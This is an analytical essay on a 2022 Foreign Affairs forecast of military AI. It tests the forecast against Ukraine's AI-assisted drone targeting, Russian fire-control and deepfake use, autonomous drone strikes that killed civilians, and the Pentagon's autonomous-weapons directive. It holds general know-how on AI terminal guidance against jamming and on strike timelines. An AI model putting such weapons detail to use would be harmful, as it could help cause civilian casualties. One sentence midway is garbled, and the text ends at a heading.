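# "A Force for the Future": the 2022 forecast of military AI by Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin, and how it has held up

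## What the article predicted and what it recommended

*A Force for the Future*, by Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin, is an eight-page essay published in the American journal Foreign Affairs in April 2022, two months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its subtitle was "A High-Reward, Low-Risk Approach to AI Military Innovation". Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin expected artificial intelligence (AI) to change how armies recruit, train, deploy and fight. They feared most that the United States would adopt it too slowly, but they also feared that haste would kill people by accident. They recommended experimenting quickly and settling safety questions before a system enters service.

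Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, directed Perry World House, the university's center for global affairs. On April 7, 2022, about two weeks before the essay came out, the center announced that he was leaving immediately to head a new US Department of Defense office that shapes policy on technologies such as AI (Perry World House, 2022). DefenseScoop reported that he then played a major part in rewriting the department's rules on autonomous weapons, so those rules are a poor independent test of the essay's advice. Kahn had also worked at Perry World House and became a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, according to the biography in her later study *Risky Incrementalism*. Resnick Samotin was a postdoctoral fellow in national security and intelligence at Columbia University. Her biography at the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace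 Studies also lists earlier work at the Good Judgment Project, which studied forecasting by asking people for probabilities and later scoring their forecasts.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) defined AI as the use of computers to simulate human behavior that requires intelligence. He distinguished it from simpler machinery by degrees. An automatic system, such as a tripwire mine, reacts mechanically to one input. An automated system follows several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system pursues a goal within limits and has some latitude in how it gets there.

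The Pentagon classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous by who or what selects the targets. After someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon system can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. With a semi-autonomous weapon system, a human operator chooses the targets, or specific groups of targets, and the weapon attacks only those. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon acts. These differences may not be visible from the outside. Horowitz noted that the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone flown by a remote pilot, would look the same if an algorithm flew it.

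Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems sort intelligence or propose targets and plans, and people decide what to do with them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, warns that such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume it leaves human judgment intact, but it narrows the choices before anyone sees them.

### The five claims

The University of Pennsylvania posted the essay's opening, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where Resnick Samotin was a fellow, quoted the passage that contains the main recommendation. The five claims below come from those two extracts, so they don't summarize all eight pages.

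1. AI will shape how militaries recruit and train people, how they deploy forces and how they fight.
2. Russia and Ukraine could both run algorithms over data from social media and the battlefield, and so direct their attacks better.
3. If the United States moves too slowly, its competitors could overtake it and put its security at risk.
4. If it moves too fast, it may skimp on safety and build AI systems that cause deadly accidents.
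5. It should move fast in invention and incubation, and deal thoroughly with safety and reliability during implementation.

Only the claim about recruiting, training, deploying and fighting is stated without "could" or "may". The last item is advice, so it can't be true or false. Horowitz and colleagues also made some claims about the present. They wrote that China, Germany, Israel and the United States had already used AI to create real-time pictures of battlefields, and that Russia had used it to make fake videos about the invasion.

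### How the argument fits together

The article's argument starts from AI's wide range of uses. Horowitz had written in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank, because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that enables many others. He saw three broad military uses: steering vehicles and aircraft without a person at the controls, interpreting information, and helping commanders manage a battle. Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI program, was meant to pick out objects in drone video with the same technique that tags holiday photographs. A technology this general will be used in personnel offices as well as on the front line. Horowitz expected armies to need new specialists who understand both operations and algorithms, and to change whom they recruit and promote to get them.

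The next premise is that other countries are adopting AI too, so delay would put the United States at a disadvantage. How large a disadvantage is less clear, as two scenarios Horowitz described in 2018 show. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, it spreads quickly and nobody keeps a lead for long, so a country that falls behind can catch up. If the most useful military systems come from specialized defense research, they spread slowly, early adopters gain more, and a great power that fails to adapt loses more. The warning that competitors could overtake the United States is strongest in the second scenario.

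"A Force for the Future" also discusses the danger of haste. Horowitz and colleagues treat safety as part of military effectiveness, since a weapon that misfires or misidentifies its target is both ineffective and dangerous. This is only true up to a point, because a commander may find a system effective enough to use while it still makes enough errors to kill civilians.

"A Force for the Future" calls slowness "a larger risk" than speed. The passage that the Atlantic Council quoted gives no calculation for this ranking, but the article's advice depends more on another premise, that speed does little harm during invention (creating a technology) and incubation (experimenting with it and with ways to use it). The harm arises at implementation, when a force puts the system into service. If that is right, a person who fears accidents more than delay can accept the same advice.

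Ranking slowness as the larger risk matters when safety work delays a system that commanders want now. Someone must then decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in accidents, and the ranking favors accepting less.

Horowitz's own account of history raises a further difficulty. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed naval war by using the carrier as a mobile airfield. Horowitz concluded that a technology's value depends on how organizations use it, and he quoted the engineer Missy Cummings on agencies that were struggling to get autonomous vehicles from development into operation. The carrier story supports fast incubation, since the Royal Navy lacked a good idea of how to use the ship. But if the delay is between experiment and service, speeding up the first two phases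 will leave more prototypes waiting to enter service and do little about the risk that "A Force for the Future" ranks highest.

### One program through the three phases

Suppose an army wants software that finds tanks in drone video. (The figures that follow are invented.)

In the invention phase, engineers collect labeled footage, train a neural network on part of it, and test it on the rest. The network finds 90 percent of the tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for tanks. These mistakes don't affect anyone outside the laboratory, so the engineers have good reason to move fast.

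During incubation, soldiers try out ways to use the software in an exercise. Suppose 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 tanks pass along a road, and the software flags 9 of the tanks and 10 of the trucks. More than half of its alarms are false, even though it is right about 99 in every 100 trucks. In a decision-support system, an analyst would check ten trucks needlessly but might still save hours of watching video. In an autonomous weapon system, the same error rate would mean ten attacks on civilians. An army should learn this during incubation, when it can do so safely as long as the weapons are not live.

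At the implementation stage, the army has to know how the software behaves in the places where it will fight, with snow, smoke, camouflage nets and decoys that the training footage may not contain. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main dangers of AI that picks targets. The army must also train operators, decide who approves a strike, and set the error rate above which it will not use the system.

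The scheme works here because the phases stay separate, but war and some kinds of software can merge them. An army under attack experiments with live weapons, so people die during incubation. An article in Lawfare argues that military competition rewards early use under uncertainty and that the harm from experiments often falls on others, which contradicts the premise that early speed does little harm. Tank-finding software can stay fixed after testing, but generative models, which produce text or images and handle many tasks, keep changing. A commentary in War on the Rocks concludes that testing once and then deploying indefinitely no longer works for them. Implementation and safety work for such models therefore have no end date.

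### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI will shape recruiting, training, deployment and fighting | Armies change whom they hire, how they build units and what tactics they use because of AI | AI stays in pilot projects, or speeds up old jobs while units and tactics remain as they were |
| Both sides in Ukraine could direct attacks better with algorithms | Both do so, and their strikes become faster or more accurate | One side does without, or the software brings no gain |
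| Competitors could overtake a slow United States | The US adopts slowly and a rival gains a military advantage from AI | The US adopts slowly and rivals gain nothing from their speed |
| Haste may cause deadly accidents | People die because a force fielded an AI system with too little testing | Years of fast fielding bring no such deaths, in forces open enough for outsiders to know |
| Fast early, careful at implementation | Programs run this way reach service soon and have few accidents | Experiments hurt people, or the final checks come too late to change the design |

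Some of these tests are much easier to apply than others. "Could" is a low bar, because one documented case on each side would make the sentence about Ukraine true. Whether the algorithms improved the attacks is a more interesting question, but answering it requires a guess at how the same attacks would have gone without them. "Shape" is also a low bar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz has since described war as increasingly different, but added that not everything had changed and that he disliked the word "revolutionary".

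The article warns of what could happen if the United States adopts AI too slowly or too hastily, but it gives no dates. If the United States adopts AI quickly, the warning about slowness is never tested. If it adopts AI slowly and stays ahead, a defender can answer that the article only said it "could" be overtaken, or that this may still happen. The warning also risks being circular, because the easiest way to tell that a country moved "too slowly" is that a rival overtook it.

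A forecast with a number and a deadline can be scored once the deadline passes. Suppose the article had given a 70 percent chance that China would field some named capability before the United States by the end of 2026. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not, where 0 is perfect. A forecast that something "could" happen can't be scored this way, because a reader can take "could" to mean 5 percent or 60 percent. Few magazine essays on strategy give such numbers, and it would be harsh to single this one out. But without them, the two warnings can be judged only by how much support they have gathered, not as simply right or wrong.

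### Is war a place where AI works?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military information systems, doubts that AI's success in business will carry over to combat. He starts from the economic argument that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, meaning the use of existing data to fill in missing information. It doesn't supply the data or the judgment, by which he means deciding what one wants. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Companies do well with AI because stable laws, common standards and millions of similar transactions give them data, and because they mostly know what they want. Wars, by contrast, are rare and differ from one another, the enemy deceives, and one's own side disagrees about its aims.

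Lindsay then finds that war meets almost none of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, or meets them only with difficulty. For example, there should be large sets of past examples, and the thing to learn should not change quickly, which conflicts with the expectation that AI will speed war up. Tolerance for error is the one condition that armies meet more easily, though not with nuclear weapons or hostages. An intelligent enemy would make matters worse, in the tank example by building decoys, corrupting the training data, or moving the fight to ground that the software has never seen. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defense program because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before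 it had to work. Lindsay's advice is to "prepare to be disappointed by AI".

A defender of the essay can point to Lindsay's concessions. He accepts that armies already use automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike). He expects the best results in logistics, personnel, recruitment, medicine and intelligence analysis, where armies most resemble civilian organizations. These uses make up a good part of what Horowitz and colleagues predicted, and they predicted that AI would shape these activities, not replace the people in them. Lindsay also accepts that automation can succeed in combat when the task is narrow and routine. A long war fought with many drones produces many such tasks and a lot of data.

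This seems to me-free reading of both sides leaves the breadth of the forecast standing and weakens the ranking of risks.

Lindsay's objection doesn't undermine the breadth of the forecast, but it makes the ranking of risks look weaker, because a country loses less by waiting if AI disappoints in combat.

Slow American adoption of military AI does not show which view is right, because it is consistent with both. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) doubts that the US military can bring about an AI transformation in the near future. Lindsay, who considers war poorly suited to AI, would expect this, and so would Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin, who feared that the Pentagon would be slow. Other countries' armies offer a better test. If they adopt AI faster and fight better as a result, the problem lies with Washington rather than with the use of AI in war.

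### Does talk of a race lower the bar for safety?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raise a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They mainly criticize AI companies and "AI safety" organizations, but their argument is also relevant to anyone who considers slowness the larger risk.

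Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy is a job for the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He proposed it during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition did not stop engineers from setting strict limits. Khlaaf and West argue that a supposed race with China now serves as a reason to drop such limits, and that AI developers replace them with looser methods of their own. One example is the developers' version of the safety case, which in established engineering is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular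 use. General tests of what a model can do cannot replace that argument because they don't address a particular use.

Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The strictest grade that Khlaaf and West list allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. If each civilian truck counts as one demand, the tank-finding software's error rate of one in 100 is on the border between the two lowest grades. At the strictest grade, ten convoys of 1,000 trucks each would produce at most one false alarm on average.

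But Horowitz and colleagues call for thorough safety work at the point where a system begins to endanger people, and they never proposed fielding unsafe systems to win a race. They agree with Khlaaf and West that unreliable AI would weaken the United States. Early experiments may also improve safety, because soldiers gain experience with AI during incubation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that growing experience with AI could reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

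The reply works if someone sets the acceptable error rate before the pressure to deploy begins, and if engineers look for hazards while the design can still change. The article's advice to be thorough at implementation doesn't require either step. It doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and an official who believes delay is the greater danger will always have a reason to accept a higher one.

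## The war in Ukraine as a test

The essay's forecast about the war was narrow. Horowitz and colleagues envisioned algorithms that would direct attacks using open-source data, meaning information that anyone can collect. Some of this had already begun. Ten days before the essay came out, Wired's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* (2022) described software from the American company Primer that automatically transcribed, translated and analyzed Russian soldiers' radio talk. It was unclear whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the same radio talk, and nothing ties the software to a strike.

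The Economist's *How Ukraine is Using AI to Fight Russia* (2024) describes the closest later match. The Open Minds Institute ran algorithms over Russian social media posts, online searches and data such as alcohol consumption to track how Russians felt about the fate of their soldiers. Its founder, Sviatoslav Hnizdovsky, said the work shaped important Ukrainian decisions, possibly including future strikes. He was describing his own product, and outsiders can hardly check whether it affected Ukraine's choice of targets.

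### How software turns a sighting into a strike

Most of the software that now guides strikes uses the armies' own data, above all video from drones. Ukraine's main system, Delta, combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one platform. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, followed one attack from an underground command post. On the live video, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and Delta marked them on a map that every nearby unit could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were closing in. When the first one missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. Delta is a decision-support system because it does not fire weapons itself.

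A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery round used to come at least 20 minutes after an enemy position was reported, and now comes within three to five. Not all of this gain comes from AI. The old delay came from a chain of radio calls, which a shared map makes unnecessary even without AI. Volunteers first built Delta as such a map, and near Kyiv in 2022 one of its founders added tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. AI plays a larger part in recognizing objects. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, quotes the head of the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center on Vezha, a Delta module that uses AI to analyze video in real time. The same center has built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers commanders' questions, but as of August 2026 commanders had not yet tested it in planning attacks.

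Ukraine also uses software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Palantir's platforms process data from satellites, drones and other sensors in one place and give commanders a picture of a section of the front in near real time. Its Gotham product also takes in social media and looks for links between seemingly unrelated items, such as moving equipment, a satellite image and an intelligence report. This is close to what "A Force for the Future" described in 2022. Palantir and Ukraine both have reason to praise the results, since the company gets a testing ground and the country gets software and investment.

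Russia has its own versions. The most widespread is Glaz/Groza, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks once. The Glaz app extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. An officer passes the result to the gun crew. After the first round lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes. None of these steps requires machine learning, so in Horowitz's terms the core of Glaz/Groza is automated rather than autonomous.

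In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their own forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine's in software for managing drones. Russia has since announced a broader system called Svod. *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that tests ended in December 2025 and that the first units should receive the system in April 2026. CSIS found that the Russian military considers its image recognition fairly mature but its text analysis still experimental. This matters for the forecast because social media is largely text. Ukraine did what Horowitz and colleagues said it could do, and Russia did it with battlefield data, but there is much less evidence that Russia mines social media to plan attacks.

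The essay also mentioned Russia's deepfake videos. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, expected the problem to grow, and it has. The Institute for the Study of War, which published *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), counted at least 35 suspected fakes from June through August 2026. Detection software flagged at least 10 of them as altered, with high confidence. Their makers insert soldiers with Russian flags into real footage of villages that Russia has not taken, so checking the location doesn't expose the fake. Most seem to come from bloggers and a few army units, not from a central program. Some units may be trying to fool their own superiors. A Russian source claimed that a general dismissed two commanders after one such video appeared.

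### Jamming and terminal guidance

In 2022 Ukraine struck Russian forces with a few Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, large drones that crews flew remotely. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones later became far more common. An FPV pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio, usually into the target.

A jammer breaks this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches its target, it gets farther from the pilot and often closer to the jammer, so the pilot tends to lose control when steering matters most. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 percent. Jamming has made thousands of drones crash, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

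With terminal guidance, software on the drone steers the last part of the flight. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen while the radio link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame, measures how far it has drifted from the point of aim, and corrects the drone's course, all without radio. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, reports that the distance at which such software can recognize a target had grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and to two kilometers in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes 36 seconds to cover one kilometer, so the pilot can lose the picture half a minute before impact and still hit the target.

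Drones that fly farther also have to cope with jammed satellite navigation. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the Ukrainian defense ministry described a second use of the camera for these drones. Onboard software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position.

Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range drones to 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalled hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away, a hit he said would have been impossible without the extra guidance. AI targeting also changes training, another part of the 2022 forecast. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to operate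 drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

Around mid-2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. In *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026), the Ukrainian news site LB.ua discusses dummy targets as a defense now that jamming may be losing its effect. Lindsay expected an intelligent enemy to build decoys. CSIS is more optimistic, and reports that AI can recognize decoys that fool people, but only if developers keep retraining it on new footage.

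### The figures and who supplied them

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS, and by November 2025 each side was making millions a year. The figure in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister who was calling for an "Army of Robots". Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of the Russian branch that flies drones, said they accounted for up to 80 percent of fire missions.

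Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported in May 2026 that drones were killing or severely wounding 35,000 Russians a month, and that Ukraine wanted to raise this to 60,000. An army at war has a strong incentive to publish a high count of enemy losses. None of these numbers measures the drones' share of all casualties, because a strike may hit nobody.

The best-known hit rates come from Bondar, whom Breaking Defense (2025) identifies as a former adviser to Kyiv. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent and cut the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two claims are consistent, since a success rate of 10–20 percent means 5 to 10 drones per hit on average, and 70–80 percent means fewer than 1.5.

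But her sources included Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers, who want the technology to look good, and a hit meant landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The success rate of manual drones is also uncertain. If it is 30–50 percent, as the unnamed official said, the rate with the software is roughly double. Crews may also save the expensive drones for targets that are easier to lock on to, which would make the software look better than it is.

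The least certain figure is the share of drones that carry any AI. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about 0.5 percent of that year's output. The share has clearly grown since. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used that many Hornets, an AI-enabled drone, in three months, according to a defense source. If production had stayed at the 2024 rate, this one model would make up 2 percent of all drones built in those months. There does not seem to be a public total for 2026 that includes every FPV drone with a guidance module.

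### Weapons that select their own targets

People often treat three things in Ukraine as one: cheap drones in large numbers, AI that helps people decide, and weapons that select their own targets. Cheap drones need no AI. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered every robot remotely, according to CSIS. The Delta and Groza systems help people decide. A drone with terminal guidance is a semi-autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definitions if the pilot chose the target before the software locked on.

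Autonomous weapon systems have appeared only recently and in small numbers. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and one of them killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts concluded that this drone had picked its own final target. The drones carried cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that killed the civilians held terrain images and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the gas station to look for something like a propane tank.

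The evidence is good but comes mainly from one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but not the wreckage of the drone that killed people. The Insider reported that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its product and denied selling it in Russia. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

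The deaths only partly fit the essay's warning about deadly accidents. The software failed to get the drone around a building, and the drone exploded before it reached its target. But the operators had aimed it at a gas station, and better testing would not have made that choice safe for the people there.

Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea and may have been the first to run one. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. The test was a one-off, and the main evidence for it is the manufacturer's word. Meduza notes that, in general, both sides have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target.

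### Did the essay foresee "precise mass"?

Horowitz later described Ukraine, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, as the best illustration of his term "precise mass". *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, which he wrote with Kahn, defines this as the high-volume use of low-cost, "increasingly autonomous" systems with accurate guidance. For decades the United States had bought small numbers of very accurate and very expensive weapons. Cheaper sensors, commercial electronics and better software now let armies field accurate weapons in large numbers.

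"A Force for the Future" partly anticipated precise mass, since it expected AI to change how forces fight and precise mass includes AI. But neither its opening nor the passage that the Atlantic Council quoted mentions cheap weapons or large numbers, which are what people notice first about this war. An FPV drone with a skilled pilot and a clear radio link is cheap and accurate with no AI on board, so it would be too generous to count every drone strike in Ukraine as a success for a forecast about AI.

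A better defense of the forecast is that jamming took away cheap drones' accuracy and terminal guidance restored some of it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the introduction to an interview with Horowitz, credits Ukraine with a hit rate above 80 percent from "low-cost precision systems". If Bondar's figures are right, cheap drones don't come close to that under jamming unless they can steer themselves. Both armies also avoid jamming by steering drones through long fiber-optic cables, but a cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break.

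### How much of the drone war is due to AI?

One of the skeptics' two main arguments is that this war is unusual. An essay in Foreign Affairs points out that neither side controls the air and that neither has managed large maneuvers with tanks, infantry and artillery since mid-2023. Small infantry groups probe fixed defenses through minefields, and short-range drones do very well under those conditions. A force that could bomb launch crews and factories might face far fewer drones.

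The other argument, made in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), is that when two technologically equal sides fight for survival, escalation ends up demanding large numbers of humans, whatever machines they started with. Ukraine wants to replace soldiers with machines because it has too few soldiers, and that shortage supports the argument. Adopting Delta also depended heavily on people changing their habits. The Ukrainian army resisted the system for years and kept using paper maps until the invasion forced it to change.

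Researchers still disagree about how deep the change goes. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged Ukraine's drones to be an evolution rather than a revolution, but that was a year before AI targeting spread to FPV drones. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded in April 2026 that the war is a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how armies fight and organize. It lists precise mass as only one of the trends involved, along with the difficulty of maneuver and the central role of networks, so someone could accept its conclusion and still think AI was a minor cause.

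A rough calculation shows how AI's contribution depends on the share of drones that carry it. The calculation uses hit rates of 75 percent for drones with terminal guidance and 15 percent for the rest, the midpoints of Bondar's ranges. If 2 percent of drones have the software, they account for about 9 percent of all hits. If one in six has it, they account for half. With a manual hit rate of 40 percent, the midpoint of the official's range, about one in three would need the software to account for half. AI's direct contribution was therefore small in 2024. By late 2026 it could be anything from modest to dominant. Knowing the share of drones with AI would settle much of the disagreement, but that figure is missing.

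The evidence so far from Ukraine supports the claim that AI will shape how militaries fight. Both armies have changed their weapons, their training and how they pass on targets partly because of AI, and each change began before 2026. But the claim doesn't cover who wins. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) found that Ukraine usually innovates first and that Russia copies and scales up what works. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 but achieved no decisive breakthrough.

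This pattern fits Horowitz's 2018 scenario in which military AI grows out of commercial technology. The Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones are civilian products that resellers stock, and Russian developers adapt AI models that anyone can download. A latecomer can buy the same parts, but it can't as easily get millions of hours of combat video or soldiers who have spent years learning to use it.

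## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has had rules since 2012 for weapons that select their own targets, though such weapons appeared in Ukraine only recently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, was the first national policy on such weapons. The department replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on January 25, 2023.

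Both versions of the rules put few restrictions on early work and add scrutiny as a weapon gets closer to service, as "A Force for the Future" recommends. This pattern was already almost ten years old when the essay came out, so the essay deserves less credit for the match.

### How the two reviews work

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon. Decision-support systems such as Ukraine's Delta would probably fall outside it.

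Every weapon the directive covers must pass realistic tests, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapon systems also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before operational use. Formal development begins once a program has matured its technology and completed a preliminary design. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the head of research for development and the head of acquisition for fielding.

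Suppose the army wants to put the tank-finding software from the earlier example into a drone that attacks whatever it finds. Engineers can build a prototype, and soldiers can try it in exercises, without asking the three officials. At the development review, the officials check that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that the design accounts for the risk to civilian trucks, and that the army has a plan for realistic tests. At the fielding review, the army must have test results showing how the drone performs against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct mistakes. Lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews. If the army later wants to send the drone against substantially different targets, or into very different terrain, it needs both approvals again.

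This matches the article's phases closely, since invention and incubation need no senior approval and implementation does. The development review improves on the article's advice, because it makes officials look for hazards while the design can still change. But the directive doesn't specify how many mistakes are acceptable. Under its rules, unintended attacks should stay at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the head of research oversees minimum thresholds for reliability. The officials could accept the drone at one mistaken truck in 100 or insist on one in 10,000, and comply with the directive either way.

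Four groups of weapons skip both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

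Most of Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance would not need the reviews because they would count as semi-autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

### What changed in 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the use of force | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Senior reviews | Before formal development and before fielding | The same, plus a flow chart and a working group to help |
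| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Modified weapons | No specific rule on new approval | New approval if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Need senior review | Exempt |
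| AI | No mention | Must follow the department's AI ethics principles |

The revised directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, compared the versions clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and judged the essence of the review process largely unchanged. Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy.

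Some of the changes tighten the rules and others loosen them. Scharre thought the clause on modified weapons was especially important, and he read the new geographic limit as ruling out weapons that roam over an unlimited area. He also noted that the army or navy can now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval.

The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from picking new targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 text drops this rule, a deletion that matters more since the war in Ukraine. The practical effect is probably small, because a drone designed to pick new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies.

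The Pentagon also had to do something about the directive because the 2012 text was due to expire on November 21, 2022. So the essay did not lead to the two reviews, and there is little reason to think it caused the update.

### Horowitz's part in it

Horowitz became director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in April 2022 and still held the post when the new version of the directive came out nine months later. By May 2025 he was back at the University of Pennsylvania. He confirmed in an article that month, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that his office had rewritten the directive (Horowitz 2025).

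His co-authors don't seem to have worked on the update. Kahn (2023) discussed it as an outside analyst in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* and called it "substantively not that different from the original". Her biography at the time listed no Pentagon post. Nothing public appears to link Resnick Samotin to the update.

"A Force for the Future" recommended a policy on autonomous weapons rather than predicting one. Horowitz, who co-wrote the essay and helped to write the Pentagon's rules, has since called those rules "a strong policy". He may well be right, but his verdict can't count as independent support for the essay.

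The 2012 version is a better test of the advice, because other people wrote it a decade earlier. Its results are hard to interpret. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. In 2022, Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the department had even tried to put one through. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to comment on individual systems.

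Allen took the lack of submissions as a sign of how rigorous the review process is. It could equally mean that people were reluctant to go through the process, or that nobody yet had a weapon worth submitting. Since no weapon has entered the review, there is no evidence from it that careful implementation prevents accidents.

### Three misreadings
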